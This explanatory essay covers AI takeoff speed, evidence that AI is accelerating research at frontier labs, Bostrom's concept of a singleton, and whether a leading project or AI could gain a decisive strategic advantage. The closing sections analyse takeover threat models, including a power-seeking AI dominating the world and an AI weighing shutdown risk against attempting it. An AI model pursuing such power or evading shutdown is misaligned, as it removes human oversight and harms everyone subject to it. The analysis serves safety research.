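A sudden jump on one AI benchmark is weak evidence of a jump in general ability, because the score can leap while ability climbs steadily. Suppose each task on a test takes ten steps, and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 60 percent of the time completes fewer than 1 percent of the tasks. At 90 percent per step it completes 35 percent, and at 99 percent it completes 90 percent. The score stays near zero during years of improvement and then shoots up. Companies can also improve their models specifically for a well-known test. An index that combines many tests smooths out such leaps, because they happen at different times on different tests.

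A smooth index is limited evidence of gradual progress, because averaging could hide a sudden gain in one skill that matters more than all the others, such as designing better AI.

### Software, chips and factories

How fast a takeoff could be also depends on what the AI has to improve. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes explosions by how much of the industry AI must take over to keep progress going. It measures the room for improvement in "effective compute", computing power adjusted for better software.

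| Type of explosion | What AI improves | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Added room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, data and other software | About 3 months to train a leading model | About 50% | 10-trillion-fold |
| AI-technology | Software and the technology of chips | Many months to produce enough new chips | About 75% | A further million-fold |
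| Full-stack | Software, chip technology and the production of chips | Years to build new chip factories | About 90% | A further 100,000-fold on Earth |

These chances apply only if AI has fully automated the work in question and neither regulation nor war interferes, so the overall odds are lower. Davidson and colleagues reached them by judgment, informed by past returns to research, and their 50 percent for software means they have little idea which outcome to expect.

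They expect AI to take over software research first, because the work is entirely digital and AI companies have plenty of data about how their own staff do it. By contrast, chip designers pass much of their knowledge from master to apprentice, and testing a new manufacturing technique requires a physical experiment. Automating chip production would also require advanced robots. A software explosion, which has the shortest delays, could therefore also start earliest, and it might take place inside a few companies. A full-stack explosion would involve mines, factories and many countries, so it would probably be more spread out and take longer, which would make the takeoff softer. If better software alone failed to sustain an explosion, better chips and more factories could still produce one later.

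Even the software loop has a delay, because big improvements usually require training a new model. Davidson and colleagues estimate that software has room for about four advances as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If every three-month training run achieved one such advance, which would be extraordinarily fast, all four would take a year. For a takeoff to take only days or weeks, AI would have to shorten training or find large gains that do not require a new model.

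## What does AI's growing part in AI research show so far?

By 2026, AI systems were writing most of the code at the companies that build them. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, as well as researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic.

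AI therefore already helps to build its successors. It is less clear how much this speeds up research or whether each gain in speed leads to another. The companies hold most of the evidence and publish only some of it.

### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March. Claude counts as leading when it carries out the work with only high-level human supervision, which is a much stricter test than writing the code. The estimate comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which also covers how well people oversee the company's AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) and how the company divides its computing power.

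Anthropic's own models did the rating, which is a weakness because a model that misunderstands research while doing it may misunderstand it in the same way while rating it. The rise from 1 percent to 26 percent within six months is probably real, since a modest bias could not produce it, but the exact level is less reliable.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a comparable account, though it mostly measures effort. Until June 2026, agents ran for fewer total hours than the company's research staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday by a human. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human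 direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

Eight hours of an agent's time may produce a week's worth of human work or nothing at all, so OpenAI's data on results are more useful than data on hours. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July for both short and long tasks. But people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours, and high-level planning remained a minimal part of what the agents produced. The most convincing evidence is a small detail about the office hours that several teams held for colleagues whose experiments had broken down. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them.

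The amount of code is a poor guide to the amount of research. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that Anthropic's reported rise in code output may overstate the gain to its researchers, though he notes that some of his colleagues disagree. If researchers spend half their time coding and half choosing and interpreting experiments, and every experiment needs both, they could complete only twice as many experiments even if coding took no time. When code is easier to write, people also write more of it for ideas they would not have bothered to test before.

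### What AI can do and where it falls short

METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is how long a skilled human takes to do the work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the time horizon on METR's largely software tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

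This scale is less reliable for long tasks. For the January 2026 version of the test, METR (2026) timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated how long the others take. It also found that the trend depends somewhat on which tasks the test includes.

METR also set tasks that depend on judgment, and the models did much worse. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability. METR's researchers scored the tests and found none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which is another reason to be cautious when a company's models rate its progress.

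However, Chan and colleagues report that AI systems working by themselves have found better solutions than human experts to an AI safety research problem. In some situations, AI systems also predict more accurately than human experts which research ideas will work. One automated system came up with ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference, though workshops can have looser standards than the main conference.

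In an internal experiment to test Claude's research judgment, Anthropic researchers went back to difficult moments in real research sessions and asked Claude what to do next. Its choice matched the human researcher's judgment 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent by April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

So AI can write code, and it also seems to have good research judgment when a task has a definite goal and experiments quickly show whether it is getting closer. Much of AI research is like this, but much of it also requires deciding what is worth finding out or whether a finished piece of work is any good, and AI does badly at that.

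### Has progress become faster?

Between August and October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They relied partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests. Scores on Anthropic's version had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

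The estimate depends heavily on how METR analysed the data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists alternatives from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low. In that case, part of the apparent speed-up isn't real.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check the 80 percent figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors.

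The pace of AI progress has also nearly doubled before, and automated research was not the cause. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index of AI capabilities began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. Companies were then starting to train "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and AI was still writing very little of the companies' code. A new method can double the pace once, whereas self-improvement would have to keep raising it. A year of data from one company is too little to show which is happening.

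Even so, the speed-up was larger than some specialists had expected. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in August that AI made its research significantly faster but did not yet double its speed.

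Under Anthropic's safety policy, the company crosses a threshold when overall progress runs, or looks set to run, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. Early in November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thought, based on METR's findings, that Anthropic had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation.

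The share of work that AI leads does not directly measure how much faster research goes. If Claude instantly finished tasks that used to take 26 percent of the staff's time, and everything else continued at the old pace, research would be about 1.35 times as fast, well short of double. Claude also speeds up the work that people lead, which may make up the difference.

Nobody knows how much faster the staff must work to double the pace of progress. Anthropic suggested that it would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it observed with an earlier model, or about a fortyfold gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that a fivefold speedup in labour would be enough. If METR is right that the pace has already doubled, mostly because of AI, Anthropic's figure was probably much too high.

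### Would the speed-up feed on itself?

An intelligence explosion requires the pace of AI research to keep rising because of what AI contributes, without adding ever more people and computers. Chan and colleagues discuss four frictions that might prevent this: diminishing returns, limits on compute and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes that take a long time.

#### Diminishing returns

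Once AI does all the research, progress accelerates only if the returns to research effort, r, are above 1. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill estimated r from the history of three subfields of AI research and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9.

These values favour an explosion, but they are very uncertain. Their 90 percent intervals run from 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so the first two include values at which progress would fade.

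Chan and colleagues calculate how quickly software progress would speed up if the central estimates were right. They use the growth model in which λ measures the gain from adding researchers and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Across the three subfields, λ averages 1.40 and β averages 1.01, so each doubling of software efficiency takes 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress would reach ten times today's pace after about 17 months.

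The estimated λ of 1.40 is suspiciously high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, when duplicated effort should keep it below twice as fast. A likely explanation is that computing power grew rapidly over the same years, so some of the progress attributed to researchers came from bigger computers. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this would make r look too high. In a software intelligence explosion, the stock of computers stays roughly constant, so that source of progress would be missing.

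The speed also depends on the sizes of λ and β, not just on r. If both were half as large, r would be the same, but progress would take about 32 months to become ten times as fast.

Other errors could push the estimate either way. Ho and Whitfill counted researchers by the names on published papers, which misses people in neighbouring fields whose work also helped. Most estimates of r cover only the first stage of training and ignore later improvements, such as better use of tools, so the true value could be higher. Economists have tested such growth models on fields that grow by a few percent a year, so nobody knows whether the models hold for a research workforce that multiplies within months.

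That workforce could be enormous. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens, or word fragments, a day. In one test, models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks with an eight-hour limit. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that the leading companies employ. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction. The calculation assumes, perhaps optimistically, that an AI as good as an expert would need no more computing power than current models.

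#### Compute and data

Twenty million researchers would still need computers for their experiments, a problem Whitfill and Wu examined in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025). Chan and colleagues conclude from it that a software intelligence explosion looks impossible if useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs.

To see why, imagine a company that can learn what works only from experiments a hundredth the size of its largest training run. Its computers can run fifty of these a month, whether it has a thousand researchers or twenty million. The larger group would choose its experiments more carefully, but much of its labour would be wasted. More efficient algorithms do not remove the limit by themselves, because they reduce the computing needed for the experiments and the largest training run in the same proportion.

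Nobody knows whether experiments have to grow in this way. Some ideas work in small models and fail in large ones, but researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and twenty million AI researchers might get much better at it. Choosing experiments better would also help. A model that reached the same result as a human expert with half the computing power would, in effect, double the supply.

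An episode at OpenAI suggests that computing power is already scarce. In August 2026 the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the computing power that researchers devoted to models of that class fell by 59 percent within a week. They offset about 85 percent of the decline by shifting computing power to other models, so they evidently had other experiments waiting. OpenAI also reports that the number of experiments per researcher reached a record that month, but its supply of computers had grown too, so AI alone doesn't explain the record.

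Training data may also run short, because the supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress beyond 2028. In mathematics and coding, developers have got around this by letting models attempt problems and learn from whether the attempts succeed. Much of AI research suits this method because an agent can change a program, run it and see whether it improved. Biology suits it less because testing an attempt may require a slow and expensive experiment.

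#### Tasks that resist automation

In an economic model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, tasks that only people can do slow the loop but need not stop it, provided that automation keeps spreading quickly enough. The model shows what could happen in principle, but Chan and colleagues concede that there are no data on which tasks will remain hard to automate or how much they would slow research.

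Evidence from 2026 suggests that setting research priorities, designing useful evaluations and judging the quality of an argument may be hard to automate. So may some lower-level work, since OpenAI's GPT-6 failed research debugging problems that experienced staff could solve in hours or days. None of these tasks looks permanently out of reach, given how fast Claude improved at choosing the next step in a research session. But the slowest task limits the overall pace of research, and averages over many tasks hide that limit.

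#### Training runs

Training a leading model can take three months or more, but there is no direct evidence on how far this would limit an explosion. By the ninth doubling in the 17-month calculation, software efficiency doubles about every two weeks. If every gain had to wait for a new three-month training run, each run would have to bring six doublings, or a 64-fold improvement, to keep up.

Developers can reduce this delay by improving a finished model without retraining it from the start, or by training more efficiently so that a shorter run reaches a given level of capability. How far either method can go is unknown. Any minimum training time that remains would limit how quickly one generation of models could follow another, which could prevent a true singularity even if progress were still very fast.

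### How near is the threshold?

*The economics of recursive self-improvement* (Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) examines when AI could keep AI progress accelerating without growth in outside inputs such as human staff and training compute. Such acceleration is necessary for a software intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues conclude from this work that the productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the required level, but that gains from newer systems are probably approaching it.

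A few weeks later, METR reported that the pace had doubled, but this does not show that Anthropic has passed this threshold, because the company was still buying more computers. Nobody has seen what would happen without them. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which is probably the most important missing evidence on the subject.

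A more capable model also isn't necessarily proportionally better at making further improvements. In *What Improves, Who Drives It*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) distinguish an AI system from its "improver", the mechanism that proposes, tests and selects changes to the system. The system may get better over many rounds while the improver stays the same. They count the process as recursive only if the improver gets better too. By this standard, much of what people call self-improving AI in 2026 isn't recursive, because the improver is automated but doesn't itself get better.

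### Explosion inside, institutions outside

Chan and colleagues think an explosion could come soon. In their view, AI systems are on track to automate most, and possibly all, AI research within a few years, and none of the four frictions clearly prevents progress from accelerating after that. They call the evidence preliminary and mixed. They argue for urgency because of the stakes, since governments would have no time to prepare once an explosion had begun.

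There are reasons to expect slower progress. According to Newsroom America, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models did badly on METR's open-ended tasks, and he said that a fuller understanding would take much more work. Max More's objection that even a very fast mind must wait for other people still applies outside the AI companies.

Chan and colleagues accept much of this. They write that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, since someone would still have to run experiments, build supply chains and satisfy regulators. An explosion in AI research could therefore leave a few companies with extraordinary systems that the rest of the world had barely begun to use.

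Institutions that slow the benefits of AI may do little to slow some of its dangers. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could help to design both viruses and vaccines. A virus spreads by itself, but people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient.

Several measurements would help show whether an intelligence explosion is coming and how soon the rest of the world would feel it. One is the gap between how well models do checkable work and how well they do open-ended work. The gap is closing if models soon design evaluations that METR wants to use. If time horizons keep doubling but models get no better at work of that kind, AI research will still need people for its most open-ended parts.

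Another is how fast progress is when computing power does not grow. Companies could report how they divide their research spending among staff, computers for experiments and computers for running AI researchers, which would allow much better estimates of r. They could also run experiments at several scales and publish how well the small-scale results predict the large-scale ones. This would give direct evidence on whether computing power is a bottleneck.

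How progress is measured also matters. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) presents Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI had released its own record a month earlier. Pretraining loss helps forecast how strong a model will be after that stage, but it leaves out the second stage, reinforcement learning, where models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore make its models much better at AI research without any change in pretraining loss.

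None of these would measure the delay between a new ability and its effects, which is central to the argument about institutions. To measure it, researchers would have to record how long hospitals, factories or government offices take to change what they do after particular abilities leave the laboratory. If the delay is still years while models improve every few months, institutions are limiting how quickly AI has effects.

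Outsiders currently depend on what the companies choose to release. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, calls these releases "patchy" and says the existing evidence is not enough to forecast where automated research will lead. It warns that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

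## What is a singleton?

To judge whether one system or group could come to control the world, we need to know what control would mean. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. He took the word from set theory, where a singleton is a set with exactly one member. Among the agency's powers would be these two:

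1. It can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy.
2. It can effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the division of territory.

A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or aliens were within reach. But the universe could contain many singletons if they were too far apart to affect one another.

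### Hegemons, monopolies and fragile world states

A hegemon is the strongest state among several. It may usually get its way, but the others still make their own decisions and may catch up. The United States had no equal in the 1990s and 2000s, yet it couldn't stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons. Assadi points out in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and artillery give it far more than a twentieth of South Korea's influence.

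A monopoly controls a market, usually under a government that can regulate it or break it up, as the United States broke up Standard Oil in 1911. A company that sold all the world's AI would have a monopoly, but it would be a singleton only if no government could make it obey.

The concept closest to a singleton is a world state. The sociologist Max Weber defined a state as a community that successfully claims a monopoly of legitimate physical violence within a territory, and a world state would hold that monopoly everywhere. It might do so for fifty years and then lose half the planet to a rebellion it had never had the means to prevent. During those fifty years it would have met Weber's definition but not Bostrom's, which requires the ability to prevent such threats. A singleton could survive a change of rulers, because an election or even a palace coup can replace everyone in charge without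 creating a second power at the top.

A singleton can be temporary under Bostrom's definition. He says one "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance and other security technologies let it stop internal challenges from emerging. It could also dissolve itself, or let the abilities that made it a singleton decay.

### The forms it could take

A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine that nobody could threaten or thwart, or a human mind that had been copied into a computer and enhanced until it took over the world. Bostrom warns against picturing a singleton as a huge, meddling bureaucracy. A machine might enforce only a few background conditions, such as basic security, and people might hardly notice it in daily life.

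A singleton might even have no government. Bostrom imagines a moral code that tells its followers to treat one another better than they treat outsiders. Suppose a country gives up 5 units a year by following the code, and gains 20 from this better treatment if the whole world follows it, or proportionally less if only part of the world does. Joining then leaves a country better off once more than a quarter of the world has joined, and the benefit grows with each new member. If followers could also detect and punish cheating, the code might spread everywhere. It would count as a singleton if it prescribed enough to make world society act in a coordinated way, which a simple rule against piracy would not do.

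Bostrom's other example is that all advanced cultures might come to hold fundamentally the same values. This example seems weaker, because two countries that each put their own survival first share a value in one sense, and it may lead them to war. To form a singleton, the cultures would have to want the same future for the world and agree well enough about how to get there.

Bostrom says that all these forms share the ability to solve global coordination problems. These are situations in which everyone would be better off if all changed their behaviour, but nobody gains by changing alone.

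### Is the concept too broad?

In the comments on Yudkowsky's blog post *Singletons Rule OK*, Carl Shulman pointed out that a shared moral code could be a singleton. A commenter called Russell replied that if the definition was that broad, the world was already in a singleton. He had a point, because most countries share some norms and punish some who break them. But those norms do not prevent wars or arms races. Pablo's stricter test, on the Effective Altruism Forum, is whether humanity behaves roughly like a coherent agent, and today it does not.

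The definition causes a subtler problem in arguments about world government. A sceptic may say that a world government would suffer from civil wars, terrorism and ethnic conflict, as national governments do. A defender can answer that a government unable to control such threats isn't a singleton. The answer is correct, but it makes the singleton's success true by definition and leaves open whether any real institution could qualify. Showing that a singleton would solve some problem therefore doesn't show that a world government would.

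### Why one might arise

The singleton hypothesis is that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton. Bostrom thinks it "more likely true than not". He sets no date, so another century of rival states would be little evidence against the hypothesis. Even a small yearly chance can add up over time. If the chance were one in a thousand each year, a singleton would have about a 63 percent chance of forming within a thousand years, provided nothing ruled it out first. Extinction would rule it out, and independent colonies scattered through space might too.

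Bostrom's historical argument is that political organisation has grown in scale, from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and now international institutions. Extending the trend leads to a singleton. Assadi notices a similar trend in evolution, from single cells to complex bodies to social animals, but also observes that no state has ever ruled the whole world. The political trend is also less steady than Bostrom's list suggests. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 today, largely because empires broke up.

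Assadi adds that a world government might not last. Even a million years of rule would be a tiny fraction of the time before Earth can no longer support life. This affects how much a singleton would matter, but not whether the hypothesis is true, since that requires only that a singleton forms.

Bostrom thinks surveillance, reliable lie detection, better communications and AI could make a singleton easier to create, while cryptography could make strong central control harder. A project with a decisive technological lead, in AI or in molecular nanotechnology, might use it to keep everyone else from catching up.

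People might also decide that they need a singleton. The League of Nations and the United Nations both followed world wars, and Bostrom suggests that another catastrophe could build support for something stronger. Assadi points out that present institutions are far from that. The International Atomic Energy Agency can withhold help with civilian nuclear power from a country that seeks a bomb, but it has no force of its own to stop that country. Assadi also warns against considering only existing institutions. In the year 600, anyone wondering who might unite the Middle East and North Africa would have thought of the Persian and Byzantine empires and missed the rise of Islam.

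In *Why a World State is Inevitable*, Wendt (2003) argues that a world state will form because people and groups struggle for recognition from others, and because states without a higher authority develop ever more destructive weapons. As war becomes too damaging, he expects states to gradually form a collective identity, then a system of collective security, and finally a world state. He guesses that this will take 100 to 200 years, though his argument does not depend on the date. The philosophers Kant and Hegel also gave conflict a central role but expected separate states to remain. Wendt replies that neither foresaw how much more damaging technology would make war.

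Destructive weapons can also help states stay separate. A country with nuclear weapons is very hard to conquer, and its rivals may avoid war with it without sharing an identity with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* calls Wendt something of an outlier and reports that practically nobody in these debates favours a coercive, centralised world government. This lack of support is a weak reason to think one won't arise, since Assadi gives examples of large changes that nobody chose.

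### What a singleton could do that rivals cannot

Suppose two hostile countries each spend a tenth of their income on weapons. Both would be richer, and neither less safe, if both spent a twentieth. But neither will cut spending alone, and neither can rely on the other's promise. Businesses can sign contracts because national governments enforce them, but Assadi notes that nobody can hold sovereign states to their agreements. A singleton could enforce the agreement or take the weapons away. Bostrom also thinks a singleton formed before a powerful new technology arrives could stop a single state or small elite from using it to take most of the world's resources.

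A singleton could also restrain competition that nobody would have chosen. Assadi gives the example of early farmers, who were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers. Farming supported more people on the same land, so farming societies tended to win when the two groups fought over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or take up farming. He suggests that competition might change digital minds similarly, by rewarding those that care only about work. In an extreme case he takes from Bostrom, they might even stop being conscious if consciousness gave them no economic advantage.

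Bostrom's largest example is a race to colonise space. In Hanson's economic model, such a race will waste much of what space has to offer unless a singleton prevents it. Suppose one group of colonists puts all its resources into founding new colonies and doubles its number of colonies in each round. Another group spends a tenth of its resources on art, science and comfort, so its number of colonies grows by a factor of 1.9 in each round. After 75 rounds, the first group has about 47 times as many colonies as the second, even if nobody preferred the first group's way of life.

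Russell doubted that evolution would have enough time to do this. The number of stars within reach is enormous, but 75 or 80 doublings would be enough to cover the whole observable universe. His objection is stronger against the evolution of new traits than against the spread of a difference that already exists.

### Nobody outside to correct it

A singleton's supremacy ends competition and so removes its benefits. When a single state adopts a ruinous economic system, Bostrom observes, other states may overtake it or intervene. Its people can emigrate, foreign inventions can reach it, and a more successful neighbour can inspire reform. None of these protections works in a bad singleton, though a good one might deliberately keep a variety of societies within it. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* emphasises the loss of emigration, because people harmed by a world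 government could not "vote with their feet" against it.

The economist Bryan Caplan developed the political side of this worry in a book chapter previewed on Econlib (2005). He argued that a totalitarian state lasts only if it can find loyal successors. While freer countries exist, it must expose its future leaders to foreign ideas or fall dangerously behind. A totalitarian world government would not face this dilemma. According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, Caplan put the risk of perpetual totalitarianism at 5 percent within the next thousand years, or about one in 20,000 per year. 80,000 Hours considers the risk much lower, because most long-lasting tyrannies would still end. Caplan's evidence also covers a short period, since he draws mainly on Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union and Mao's China.

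Hanson worries more about decay. In *Will World Government Rot?*, he notes that large software systems, legal codes, firms and empires tend to become rigid with age, while industries with many competing firms tend to keep improving. He asks which group a world government would belong to and leaves the question open. He later decided he had missed a worse danger, a world government that works well but has bad values, which he describes in *Beware Competent World Govt*.

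Critics of world government have long feared that it would be too weak or too strong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records the objections that a remote global authority would make laws ineffectual and that a strong one would destroy distinct cultures. Kant combined the two fears, writing that laws lose their force as a government's range expands, and that a "soulless despotism" then collapses into anarchy. The philosopher Pauline Kleingeld thinks he was objecting only to a world state created by force, but *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State* disputes this because Kant accepted that civil society usually began with violence. If Kant was right that a world state would fall apart, it would not be the perpetual tyranny that Caplan fears.

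Many of these objections apply to human governments. An AI need not age and die, so it might have no succession problem, which would make permanent rule easier, whether good or bad. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post feared any absolute power, citing Lord Acton's warning that power corrupts, and another replied that "Acton is for humans". An AI might lack the human appetite for power, but it could still have the wrong goals from the start, and nobody outside it could correct them.

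Shulman thought that uncertainty about morality was a reason to want a singleton. He argued that a singleton could dissolve itself if it turned out to be a mistake, whereas nobody could recall colonists already spreading through space. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) proposes something similar for an AI project that might grow into a world government. The project's member countries would agree at the outset to renegotiate its terms after a fixed number of years, as the members of the satellite organisation Intelsat did. Both ideas depend on the singleton being willing to give up power, since by definition no one could force it to.

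Creating a singleton may be dangerous even if the result would be good. Hanson was wary of the total war that might be needed to create one, and Bostrom also points to the harm of trying to impose one on powerful opponents. He adds that trying to prevent one could sometimes do harm too.

### Coordination without a single ruler

The case for a singleton is weaker if rivals can solve the same problems without one. Assadi describes how the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, stopped overfishing in the 1970s. They limited the number of licences, drew lots for numbered fishing spots and moved along one spot each day, so that everyone got a turn at the best ones. They policed the system themselves. Countries have also cooperated to limit CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. A dangerous military technology would be harder to restrain, because one rival that cheated in secret might gain a great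 deal.

Strong defences could also help. If a community could hold off any attacker using few resources, it could ignore much of the competition around it and live as it liked.

Assadi argues that without a world government, strong coordination or strong defences, it is hard to see how humanity could avoid a future determined by competition. Suppose someone gives a world government an even chance, strong coordination an even chance if there is no world government, and strong defences an even chance if there is neither. The chance of having none of them is then one in eight. These odds are only illustrative, but to dismiss the danger, one would have to be very confident that humanity will have at least one of the three.

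But if coordination became strong enough, it might be a singleton in Bostrom's broad sense. Assadi concedes that the boundary is fuzzy. For example, he can't tell whether the United States was one state or many under the Articles of Confederation, between 1781 and 1789.

### Singletons without AI, and AI without a singleton

A conqueror could create a singleton without AI. Assadi imagines a nuclear power that suddenly learns to block every missile while no other country can. That country might be able to conquer the world, though it would still need a way to keep its supremacy.

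Superintelligence need not produce a singleton. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) criticises researchers for usually picturing advanced AI as one supremely capable agent, when it could be a team or a community of agents. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) describes AGI as a "state of affairs", a mature economy of many AI agents that find and meet people's needs. Part of the argument is that a market of specialised agents may do better than one central system, because knowledge is scattered and resources are scarce. Such a market could still exist inside a singleton if all the agents were under a single authority.

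*From AGI to ASI* (2026) also allows for central coordination. The agents it describes might all be copies of one system and communicate so quickly that a single leader could, in a sense, talk to every member at once. Such a group would act much more like one agency than a human company does, but it would not be a singleton if another group of similar strength could resist it.

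## Could a takeoff make one project or one AI a singleton?

A project that reached superintelligence first might be able to stop everybody else from getting there. Bostrom raised this possibility in *Superintelligence*, and the argument has four steps:

1. One project is ahead of all the others.
2. Its takeoff takes less time than its nearest rival needs to catch up.
3. During the takeoff, its lead grows into a decisive strategic advantage, which Bostrom defines as a lead in technology and other resources large enough to permit complete world domination.
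4. The project, or the AI it has built, uses that advantage to become a singleton and manages to stay one.

The first step is easy because somebody is nearly always ahead. The second depends on how long the takeoff lasts. A six-week takeoff could end before a rival four months behind began its own, whereas a ten-year takeoff would leave time for that rival and many others to start theirs. The third step, gaining a decisive strategic advantage, concerns only what the leader could do, so a government might hold such an advantage for years and never use it.

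*The polarity problem* calls an outcome "unipolar" if one AI controls the future and "multipolar" if several share control. It starts from the intuition that a unipolar outcome is likely if the first power-seeking AI gains power quickly compared with the lag before the next one. This comparison doesn't show how much power the first AI would gain from a given lag.

### What a four-month lead is worth

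A rival's systems could improve along the same curve as the leader's, always four months behind. If capability doubles every year, the leader's system is 1.26 times as capable as the rival's. If it doubles every month, the leader's is 16 times as capable, and if it doubles every fortnight, about 400 times. A fast takeoff could therefore turn an ordinary commercial lead into an enormous gap in capability, even if the leader does nothing unusual.

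A project's power depends on its share of the world's computers as well as on how capable its AI is. Suppose that capability means research done per computer, that the leader owns 5 percent of the world's AI computers, and that everyone else is four months behind. If capability doubles every year, the leader does about 6 percent of the world's AI research. If it doubles every month, the leader does about 46 percent, which is still less than the rest of the world combined. The leader dominates only if capability doubles every fortnight, when it does about 95 percent.

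A better weapon design is useless until a factory builds the weapon. A weaker country can also deter an attack without matching the leader's strength. If it can fire a hundred nuclear missiles and the leader can stop 99, the leader may still lose a city.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945, when it tested the first atomic bomb, until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own. The bombs' advantage over chemical explosives was far larger than any gap in the four-month example. Yet the United States did not become a singleton or even stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb.

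The early American lead in nuclear weapons was probably not decisive. The United States had only about nine bombs at the end of 1946 and about fifty at the end of 1948. It could have destroyed some Soviet cities, but it would have struggled to occupy the country or to keep the Soviet army out of Western Europe.

American leaders also did not try to use the monopoly for conquest. The philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed a preventive strike, but the government offered the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put atomic energy under an international authority. The Soviet Union rejected it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) observes that the pursuit of a monopoly gave way to mutual deterrence.

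The comparison with AI is imperfect because the leader in a takeoff would have a system that speeds up its own research, whereas the American lead in atomic bombs did not compound. The case is better evidence about the fourth step, since it shows that people with a frightening advantage may hesitate to use it.

Bostrom thought an AI might hesitate less than a government, which is divided, unsure of its facts and afraid of the consequences of war. An AI with a single set of goals might have fewer of these restraints. This is plausible, but an AI would also have reason to be cautious if its operators would shut it down after a failed attempt.

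### Does the lead last?

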